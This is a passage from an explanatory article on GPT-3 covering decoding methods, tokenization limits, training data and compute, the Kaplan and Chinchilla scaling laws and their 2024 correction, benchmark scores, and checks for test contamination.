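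The order reversed after Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a large mixture of tasks written as prompts. The best model was then an encoder-decoder pretrained to fill in hidden spans, even though that objective gives a training signal on only about 18% of tokens.

*Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared encoder-decoder and decoder-only models with 150 million to 8 billion parameters. The decoder-only models used computation more efficiently in pretraining and were far better at zero-shot and few-shot tasks before tuning. After instruction tuning, the encoder-decoders matched or beat them and ran faster. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) describes converting Google's decoder-only Gemma 2 models into encoder-decoders. After instruction tuning, a version with a 2-billion-parameter encoder and a 2-billion-parameter decoder outperformed the original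 2-billion-parameter model by about 7% while needing similar computation to run.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that decoder-only models look stronger after pretraining mainly because the tests resemble their training task. They attribute the industry's move to this design mostly to the success of the GPT models rather than to any failure of encoder-decoders. Their results support that view for models up to 8 billion parameters, but leave open whether it holds for far larger commercial models. On this evidence, the causal decoder was the better choice for GPT-3, which OpenAI meant to use without tuning.

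### Choosing a token from the probabilities

When the program draws a token at random, a setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides every score z by the temperature T before the softmax:

p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub> / T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub> / T)

A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. As T approaches 0, the probability of picking the most likely token approaches 1. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. The table shows both methods applied to the four-token vocabulary used earlier to explain the loss.

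| Token | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| coffee | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| soup | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| sand | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 |

Cutting off the tail matters because the softmax never gives any token a probability of zero. If unsuitable tokens together have 2% of the probability at each step, the chance of drawing at least one of them over 200 tokens is 98%, and every later prediction then has that token in its context. A related method, top-k sampling, keeps a fixed number of tokens. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out that top-p adjusts the number at each step, so it can keep one token when the continuation is obvious and hundreds when many continuations are plausible.

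*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced top-p sampling, found that always choosing the most probable text produced output that was much more predictable than human writing and tended to repeat itself. Unrestricted sampling produced text that was too unpredictable. Top-p sampling performed best overall in an evaluation that included human judgements.

Brown and colleagues chose the decoding method to suit the task. For poems in the style of Wallace Stevens, they sampled at temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.9. For benchmark questions with free-form answers, they used beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel (four in this case) and keeps the most probable.

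### Spelling and arithmetic

Because of tokenization, the network doesn't receive the letters of a word. GPT-3's tokenizer splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into "ant", "idis", "establishment", "arian" and "ism", and the network receives one vector for each of these five tokens. It can learn spellings only indirectly, for example from texts that spell words out.

Brown and colleagues tested this with word puzzles, giving GPT-3 100 worked examples in each prompt. It recovered about 67% of words that had a random symbol or space between adjacent letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", but fewer than 1% of words spelled backwards, such as "stcejbo". This is probably because the inserted symbols force the tokenizer to split the word into single letters, while a reversed word breaks into arbitrary chunks.

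Later models are better at spelling. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), LLaMA3-8B correctly spelled out 94% of single tokens and Amber-6.7B only 59%, though each model was tested on its own set of tokens. All the models tested got the first letter right at least 94% of the time and made more mistakes on later letters.

Even large models used to answer that "strawberry" contains two Rs. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) links this error to tokenization and adds spelling information to the token vectors. Models of 40 million to 800 million parameters trained this way could count the Rs, and they also improved on standard benchmarks unrelated to spelling.

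Byte-pair encoding causes a similar problem with numbers. It joins digits that often occur together, so it may split two numbers of the same length in different places, and digits with the same place value then don't line up. In a few-shot test, GPT-3 solved every two-digit addition but only about a quarter of four-digit ones. Longer sums also need more carrying, and GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1, so tokenization can't be the whole explanation.

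Better evidence comes from changing the tokens without changing the model, as *Broken Tokens?* (2025) did with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model did better on tasks such as finding words to fit an acronym when its input was split into single characters, and better at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers when the digits were grouped differently. The model already had the necessary ability, but the usual tokens made it harder to use.

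OpenAI has changed its vocabularies since GPT-3. GPT-4's vocabulary separates the space from the digit, so both 2s in "2 + 2" are the same token. Text in other languages also takes fewer tokens now. The Japanese for "happy birthday", nine characters long, takes 14 tokens in GPT-3's vocabulary and 8 in GPT-4o's.

### Decoder-only models in 2026

Current decoder-only models follow this outline, with changes to several parts. Most have replaced the table of position vectors with rotary positions, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its place in the text. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

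Many large models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many feed-forward blocks instead of one, and a small learned router picks a few of them for each token. Feed-forward blocks hold most of a model's parameters, so the model can be much larger without a matching rise in computation per token.

Contexts have grown from GPT-3's 2,048 tokens to about a million in several leading models. Dense attention over a million tokens compares roughly 240,000 times as many pairs as over 2,048, so developers often combine it with local attention, much as GPT-3 did. Rotary positions remove the fixed limit on length, but a model still needs further training to handle long texts well. The decoder-only models that Zhang and colleagues trained on 2,048-token sequences kept a fairly steady perplexity up to about 4,096 tokens, but their predictions got worse beyond that.

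## What did training GPT-3 take, and how should compute be spent?

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web, using about 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations. OpenAI followed the scaling research of the time, which recommended very large models and comparatively little text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a smaller model trained on more text would have performed better with the same compute.

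### Choosing the text

Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Brown and colleagues took 45 terabytes of compressed text from 2016 to 2019 and reduced it to 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens.

OpenAI filtered Common Crawl with a simple classifier trained to distinguish its raw pages from curated text, such as Wikipedia and books. The classifier scored each page from 0 to 1, with higher scores for pages more like the curated text. OpenAI then kept each page with probability (2 − score)<sup>−9</sup>, so a page with a score of 0.9 had a 42% chance of staying, one with 0.5 had a 2.6% chance, and one with 0 had about a 0.2% chance. This random selection let in some pages unlike the curated text, which a fixed cutoff would have excluded.

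Brown and colleagues also removed near-duplicate documents, which shrank the data by about 10% on average. They tried to remove passages that appeared in their benchmarks, but a bug left some in. Finally, they added four curated datasets.

| Dataset | Tokens (billions) | Share of training mix | Passes during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 19 | 22% | 2.9 |
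| Books1 | 12 | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 8% | 0.43 |
| English Wikipedia | 3 | 3% | 3.4 |

Brown and colleagues drew more often on the datasets they considered better, rather than sampling each in proportion to its size. Proportional sampling would have made Common Crawl 82% of the training text and Wikipedia 0.6%. Training went through Wikipedia more than three times but used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl pages. Repeating text makes memorization more likely, but they accepted a little memorization in exchange for better data.

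### The training run

Each of the eight models trained on 300 billion tokens. The batch size is the number of tokens over which training averages the gradient for each parameter update. The learning rate controls the size of each update.

| Parameters | Layers | Batch size (tokens) | Peak learning rate | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 | 0.5 million | 6.0 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 2.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
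| 350 million | 24 | 0.5 million | 3.0 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 6.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 760 million | 24 | 0.5 million | 2.5 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| 1.3 billion | 24 | 1 million | 2.0 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 2.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| 2.7 billion | 32 | 1 million | 1.6 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 4.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| 6.7 billion | 32 | 2 million | 1.2 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
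| 13 billion | 40 | 2 million | 1.0 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 96 | 3.2 million | 0.6 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

Larger models can typically use larger batches but need a lower learning rate. For GPT-3, the batch grew from 32,000 tokens to 3.2 million early in training, so the whole run took roughly 100,000 updates. The learning rate rose during the first 375 million tokens, fell gradually to a tenth of its peak by 260 billion tokens, and stayed there until the end.

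GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more than fits in the memory of one V100, the chip OpenAI used. OpenAI therefore spread the network over many chips, splitting both the individual matrices and the stack of layers.

### Operations and energy

The amount of compute follows from the number of parameters and tokens. When the network processes a token, it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards to find the gradients takes about twice as many, so training needs about six operations per parameter per token:

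C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For GPT-3, 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion gives 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, the figure in the paper. Rounding the model to 175 billion parameters gives 3.15 × 10<sup>23</sup>. A machine performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would need about ten years to train GPT-3. The seven smaller models together took only 14% as much compute as GPT-3.

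This count leaves out the work of comparing positions in attention. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for this extra work, which adds about 1.4% to the count for a network of GPT-3's shape.

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, estimated the energy. They calculated that 10,000 V100 chips would have needed 14.8 days, at the speed of 24.6 trillion operations per second that OpenAI measured for each chip. That was about a fifth of the chip's theoretical maximum. Each chip and its supporting equipment drew 330 watts, and cooling and other overheads added 10%:

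10,000 × 330 watts × 14.8 days × 24 hours × 1.10 ≈ 1,290 megawatt-hours

Patterson and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted the equivalent of 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about three times the emissions of a passenger jet flying from San Francisco to New York and back. The emissions estimate is less certain than the energy estimate because it assumes the average US electricity mix. Neither includes preliminary experiments or the manufacture of the chips.

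Running the trained model took little energy by comparison. Brown and colleagues estimated 0.4 kilowatt-hours for 100 pages of output, so GPT-3 would have to generate about 320 million pages to use as much energy as its training did.

### The 2020 scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of model size, data and compute. Kaplan and colleagues, who worked mostly at OpenAI, derived several by training transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. When model size was the only limit, the loss followed a power law:

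L = (8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> / N)<sup>0.076</sup>

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the model's loss by 2<sup>−0.076</sup>, or 0.95, whatever the starting size. The loss followed similar power laws, with exponents of 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, so ten times the compute reduced the loss by about 11%. The network's shape mattered much less, and changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly.

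A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues found that, for compute C, the best model size grew as C<sup>0.73</sup> and the best amount of data as C<sup>0.27</sup>. With ten times the compute, the best model would therefore be 5.4 times larger but trained on only 1.9 times as much text. Larger models learned more from each token, so the best use of compute was to train a very large model and stop well before its loss levelled off.

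OpenAI used these laws to help choose GPT-3's size and data, which came to only 1.7 training tokens per parameter. Even the smaller GPT-3 models were large for their compute. The 2.7-billion-parameter version took about as much compute as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with 355 million parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens.

GPT-3 extended the scaling law for compute by another factor of 100, and Brown and colleagues saw at most a slight departure from it. The smooth trend doesn't show that they split compute between model size and data in the best way. All eight models trained on the same number of tokens, so the experiment didn't test other splits.

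### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested how to split compute between model size and training text at DeepMind. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed the compute at nine levels and varied the model size at each. Intermediate sizes did better than very small models and very large ones, which could train on only a little text before the compute ran out.

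As compute (C) rose, the best model size grew as C<sup>0.49</sup> and the best amount of data as C<sup>0.51</sup>. Two other methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46 for model size. Model size and data should therefore grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for about three times the model size and three times the text.

To check this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. The table also gives accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, when the prompt includes five worked examples.

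| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 67.6% |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on almost every test with a quarter of the parameters. This comparison is the strongest evidence for the new split, though it covers only one pair of large models. GPT-3 is less comparable because it used about half as much compute and different data. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model of GPT-3's size would need about 3.5 trillion tokens, nearly 12 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

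Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss:

L = E + A / N<sup>α</sup> + B / D<sup>β</sup>

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which corresponds to the entropy of the text. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. Their published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For GPT-3, this gives:

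1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00

For Chinchilla, the size term rises to 0.08, the data term falls to 0.16, and the total is 1.94. Too little data accounts for about 80% of GPT-3's loss above the ideal. These figures are predictions for models trained on DeepMind's text with DeepMind's tokenizer, not measurements of GPT-3.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which works best when it falls gradually and reaches its minimum at about the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues used a schedule of the same length for all their models and took losses from partway through long runs as estimates for shorter ones. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the loss was worse than a properly scheduled short run would have achieved. This made training on less text look less effective than it was, which contributed to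 the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

The 2020 models were also much smaller. Many had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had more than 500 million. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size doesn't follow a perfectly straight trend, so a line fitted to small models can give the wrong size for large ones.

Kaplan and colleagues also left the token and position vectors out of their parameter counts, which matters most for small models. One of their smallest networks, with two layers and a width of 128, has about 0.4 million parameters in its layers and 6.4 million in its token vectors. A network the size of GPT-2 has about 3,750 times as many parameters as this one if the vectors are left out, but only about 220 times as many if they are included. Leaving them out can therefore make the best model size appear to grow faster with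 compute than it does.

### Correcting the Chinchilla formula

The 2022 formula implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although DeepMind's other two methods pointed to about 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues investigated the discrepancy by reconstructing 245 of the data points from a published chart. They read each model's loss from the colour of its dot, set aside five outliers and fitted the formula again.

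They found two mistakes. First, the paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. Second, the program that fitted the formula had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed the second mistake, which also explained why their margins of error were implausibly narrow. Margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

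The corrected formula is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2085.43 / D<sup>0.3658</sup>

It gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. The table compares the two versions.

| Formula | Model | Ideal loss | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | GPT-3 | 1.690 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Published in 2022 | Chinchilla | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
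| Corrected in 2024 | GPT-3 | 1.817 | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.01 |
| Corrected in 2024 | Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The correction nearly halves GPT-3's data term, but this term still accounts for about 70% of the model's loss above the ideal. Chinchilla's advantage shrinks from 0.07 to 0.03 nats, and part of that advantage comes from its larger compute budget. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best use of GPT-3's compute would have been to train a 51-billion-parameter model on about 1 trillion tokens. That model's predicted loss is 1.99, only slightly lower than GPT-3's.

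### Including the cost of running the model

GPT-3's size was a bigger disadvantage after training. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, needs about 350 billion operations per token. The table shows four combinations of model size and amount of training data for which the corrected formula predicts the same loss as GPT-3's.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training operations | Operations per generated token |
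|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 350 billion |
| 40 billion | 0.8 trillion | 20 | 1.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 80 billion |
| 20 billion | 2.1 trillion | 103 | 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 40 billion |
| 10 billion | 15.8 trillion | 1,580 | 9.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 20 billion |

The 40-billion-parameter model takes the least compute to train, about 40% less than GPT-3, and less than a quarter as much as GPT-3 to run. The 20-billion-parameter model takes more compute to train than the 40-billion-parameter model but half as much to run, so it uses less in total once it has processed about 1.4 trillion tokens for users. Below about 6 billion parameters, the size term alone exceeds GPT-3's total loss above the ideal, so no amount of text could make up the difference. The last row is the least reliable because it lies far outside the range of the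 original experiments.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. Developers now deliberately train small models far past that ratio to make them cheap to run. This makes sense for a popular product. Even in 2021, Patterson and colleagues cited an estimate by the chip maker NVIDIA that running models made up 80–90% of the machine-learning workload.

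### Limits on data

Following the Chinchilla rule takes a lot of text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 1 trillion parameters would need 21.2 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion. GPT-3's five datasets contained about 0.5 trillion tokens in total.

A developer who runs out of new text can repeat what it has, as OpenAI did with Wikipedia, but the formula doesn't predict how much the repetition helps because all of DeepMind's runs used less than one full pass through the data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for higher-quality text, so 20 tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb for one kind of data. Developers also train on synthetic data, which is text that models generate.

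### Training efficiency in 2026

The scaling laws describe how to divide compute for a given training method, but the methods have also improved. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency was rising about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could reach the same ability each year with about a sixth of the previous year's compute.

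Efficiency gains can differ greatly between small and large training runs, which a single average rate doesn't show. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, mixtures of experts might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10<sup>25</sup>. It would therefore be wrong to estimate the compute needed to retrain GPT-3 today by dividing its original compute by six for every year since 2020.

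Recent figures from Anthropic suggest how much these improvements matter. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, co-lead author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now at Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations (about 320 times GPT-3's compute), and many had used far fewer. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that these included models that advanced the frontier.

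backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there noted that "most" does not rule out the largest Claude models having used more.

Jared Kaplan, the other lead author in 2020 and now Anthropic's chief science officer, discussed the reasons on the same day in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. According to 机器之心, he thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a single run.

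Laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations to identify frontier models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10<sup>25</sup>, about 32 times GPT-3's compute.

Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need it not only for the final training run but also to experiment with new methods, generate synthetic data and do reinforcement learning.

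## What could GPT-3 do without tuning?

Given only a prompt, GPT-3 beat the best earlier systems at predicting the last word of a passage and at answering trivia questions. It scored far below fine-tuned systems on most reading comprehension tests, and it did little better than guessing at comparing two sentences. These results date from 2020, and later models have done better.

### How the tests worked

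For a few-shot test, Brown and colleagues drew worked examples at random, usually from the task's training set. They put these examples, typically 10 to 100, before the question and left the model's parameters unchanged. More examples usually helped, but not always, so where possible they tried different numbers of examples on a separate set of questions and used the number that worked best.

For multiple-choice questions, a program used GPT-3 to calculate how likely each option was as a continuation of the prompt and picked the most likely one, instead of having GPT-3 write out an answer. For most tests, the program compared likelihood per token so that longer options were not at a disadvantage.

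Three tests used a different correction, which divides an option's probability after the question by its probability after a bare "Answer:". This removes the advantage of phrases that are common whatever the question. For example, one science question asks which skin surface produces the most heat when someone rubs their hands together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "wet palms" has a probability of 0.0006 after the question and 0.00003 after the bare "Answer:", while "dry palms" has 0.0004 and 0.00001. The ratios are 20 for "wet palms" and 40 for "dry palms", so the program correctly picks "dry palms".

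### Finishing a passage

In LAMBADA, a model must predict the last word of a paragraph, which is hard to guess without the rest of the paragraph. The best earlier score was 68.0%, from a model with 17 billion parameters. GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot and 86.4% few-shot.

The examples helped because the passage alone doesn't indicate that it should end after one more word. Brown and colleagues' prompt included the unfinished sentence "George bought some baseball equipment, a ball, a glove, and a". The expected answer is "bat", but "new" or "pair" could also come next in a longer sentence. A good next-token predictor gives those words some probability, but the test counts them as wrong.

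For the few-shot test, Brown and colleagues replaced the last word with a blank, then added an arrow and the missing word. After several such examples, the most likely continuation is a single word that completes the sentence. GPT-3's perplexity on the final word fell from 3.00 to 1.92. A version without the blanks scored only 77.8%, which suggests that most of the gain came from showing what form the answer should take.

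With one example, GPT-3 scored 72.5%, worse than with none, perhaps because it needed several to pick up the pattern. The smallest model, with 125 million parameters, did worse even with many examples, falling from 42.7% with none to 22.0%.

### Answering questions from memory

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with 64. It could not look up documents, so the facts had to come from its parameters. A fine-tuned 11-billion-parameter T5 model, also without documents, scored 50.1%, or 60.5% with extra pretraining designed for question answering. The previous best, 68.0%, came from a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents.

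GPT-3 did worse on Natural Questions, scoring 29.9% few-shot, compared with 36.6% for the better T5 model and 44.5% for the system with search. Brown and colleagues thought these questions required finer details from Wikipedia than GPT-3 had stored.

### Mixed and weak results

The table gives a wider selection of scores. CoQA and DROP give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

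| Test | Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation about a passage | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the best ending | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| Winogrande | Working out what a word refers to | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| ARC (Challenge) | Hard school science questions | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 78.5 |
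| RACE-h | High-school English exams | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| DROP | Counting and calculating from a passage | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |

SuperGLUE combines eight language tasks into one score. GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, compared with 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system. GPT-3 did beat a fine-tuned BERT-Large, which scored 69.0 after training on 125,000 examples. Other systems had reached human level on SuperGLUE by March 2021, according to AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford University.

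GPT-3's scores varied widely across the eight tasks. It scored 92.0% on COPA, a test of choosing the more likely cause or effect of an event, close to the record of 94.8%. On WiC, a test of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the WiC prompt, and none worked well.

ANLI has a similar format. The task is to decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33%. GPT-3's few-shot scores on ANLI's three rounds were 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2%. One possible cause of these low scores is the causal mask, which prevents the network from using the statement when it processes the passage. Brown and colleagues suggested that a model without this restriction might do better, but they didn't train one.

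GPT-3 translated into English better than out of it. On BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely the wording matches a human translation, it scored 39.5 from Romanian into English and 21.0 from English into Romanian. English made up 93% of the words in its training text, and its tokenizer was also built for English.

### Arithmetic

Brown and colleagues wrote 2,000 random problems for each type of calculation and counted only exact answers. The table shows few-shot accuracy.

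| Number of digits | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 100% | 98.9% |
| Three | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| Four | 25–26% | 25–26% |
| Five | 9–10% | 9–10% |

GPT-3 also got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right, and 21.3% of expressions with three one-digit numbers, such as 9 × (7 + 5).

To check whether GPT-3 could have memorized the answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the three-digit problems. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The search covered only two ways of writing each problem, so it could have missed some. But there are a million possible three-digit additions, so GPT-3 is unlikely to have scored 80% by memorizing individual sums.

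### Could readers recognize its news articles?

Given only the first sentence of a news story, GPT-3 often continued the sentence as if it were a tweet and added made-up replies. Brown and colleagues got the model to write news articles by putting three real ones in the prompt, followed by the title and subtitle of a fourth.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested whether people could tell news articles written by GPT-3 from those written by journalists. GPT-3 and seven smaller models each wrote articles of about 200 words for 25 headlines from newser.com. Around 80 people in the United States took a quiz for each model, in which about half of the articles were by journalists. Excluding "I don't know" answers, they correctly judged whether a human or a machine had written an article 52% of the time for GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 76% for the smallest model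 and 86% for a deliberately bad one. In a smaller experiment with articles of about 500 words, readers again scored 52% for GPT-3.

For each headline, a program generated five outputs and chose the one closest in length to the real article, so nobody handpicked the best. But participants were asked not to look anything up, and factual errors are one of the main clues that an article is machine-written, since GPT-3 had no information about the events beyond the headline and subtitle. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-3 could imitate the style of short news articles, but provides little evidence about their accuracy. Results also varied by article. Only 12% of readers' judgements were right for GPT-3's story about a split in the United Methodist Church, compared with 61% for one about the actor Joaquin Phoenix.

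### Had GPT-3 already seen the tests?

Many test questions, and the passages they draw on, are on the web, so GPT-3's training data might have included them. Researchers call this contamination. A model that has memorized the answers can score high without being able to do the task.

Brown and colleagues tried to remove test passages from GPT-3's training text by searching for shared runs of 13 words, but a bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. They discovered the bug only after training the model, when retraining would have cost too much.

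"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" measured how overlap between test questions and training data might have affected GPT-3's scores. For most tests, the researchers flagged any question that shared a run of 8 to 13 words with a training document, then calculated GPT-3's score on the remaining "clean" questions. A much lower clean score would suggest memorization.

| Test | Questions flagged | Score on all questions | Flagged only | Clean only |
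|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 17% | 71.2 | 70.8 | 71.3 |
| PIQA | 29% | 82.3 | 89.9 | 79.3 |
| LAMBADA | 43% | 86.4 | 86.9 | 86.0 |
| Winograd | 60% | 88.6 | 90.2 | 86.2 |
| DROP | 93% | 36.5 | 37.0 | 29.5 |
| QuAC | 99% | 44.3 | 44.3 | 54.1 |

On most tests, GPT-3's clean score, which leaves out questions that may have appeared in its training data, was almost the same as its full score. Brown and colleagues marked the PIQA and Winograd results as doubtful. PIQA asks about everyday physical tasks, such as how to apply sealant to wood, and its clean score was 3 points lower. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop, so the flagged questions may simply be easier, though Brown and colleagues couldn't prove this. The doubt matters because GPT-3's official PIQA score of 82.8% beat the earlier record of 79.4%, while its clean score was about level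 with that record.

Winograd tests whether a model can tell which noun a pronoun refers to. The training text contained 132 of its problems, though in a different format. (The paper's main text gives the share of questions flagged by the search as 45%, not 60%.) For DROP and QuAC, two reading comprehension tests, every match that Brown and colleagues inspected contained the passage but not the questions and answers. So few clean questions remained, only 38 for QuAC, that the scores on them mean little. Brown and colleagues left out several language modelling tests because almost all of the text was in the training data.

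The check makes it unlikely that memorized answers explain GPT-3's results as a whole. If they did, the largest model's scores should have dropped the most on the clean questions, but the small models' scores changed similarly. The check is much weaker evidence about any single score, because the clean questions may be easier or harder than the flagged ones, which could hide an effect of memorization or create a false one. It also can't detect paraphrased questions, because it works by matching words.

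Later studies ran into the same difficulties. *GLaM* (2021) applied a very similar method to a different training set and found that only 3.8% of the questions in ANLI's first round were clean, compared with 80% for GPT-3. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) notes that even a long match may not reveal the answer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) estimated how much contamination raised each score, and found a large effect on some tests but none on some others that had many matches. *SRPO* (2026) still used the method, and flagged three of 500 mathematics problems for sharing eight tokens in a row with its training data, but all three matches were common phrases.

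### How the smaller models compared

The table shows how much four of the eight models improved when the prompt included examples. Scores are accuracy in percent, except for SuperGLUE, where they are averages on the public development questions.

| Test | Setting | 125 million | 2.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Zero-shot | 42.7 | 67.1 | 72.5 | 76.2 |
| | Few-shot | 22.0 | 78.1 | 81.3 | 86.4 |
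| SuperGLUE | Zero-shot | 40.6 | 50.1 | 54.4 | 58.2 |
| | Few-shot | 50.2 | 64.3 | 66.9 | 73.2 |
| TriviaQA | Zero-shot | 4.2 | 31.3 | 41.8 | 64.3 |
| | Few-shot | 7.0 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| Two-digit addition | Zero-shot | 0.7 | 1.1 | 15.4 | 76.9 |
| | Few-shot | 2.0 | 8.9 | 55.5 | 100.0 |

On SuperGLUE, the advantage of few-shot prompts over prompts without examples grew from about 10 points for the smallest model to 15 for GPT-3. On TriviaQA, however, the advantage reached 16 points for the 13-billion-parameter model and then fell to 7 for GPT-3, because GPT-3 did much better than the smaller model without examples. Addition improved abruptly between the two largest models, while most other scores rose more gradually.

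### The same test today

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the exam-style test on which GPT-3 scored 43.9%. Guessing gives 25%, and most other models of the time scored close to that. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) cites an estimate of 89.8% for human experts and a forecast that the best model would reach 57.1% by June 2022. DeepMind's Gopher had passed the forecast score by December 2021.

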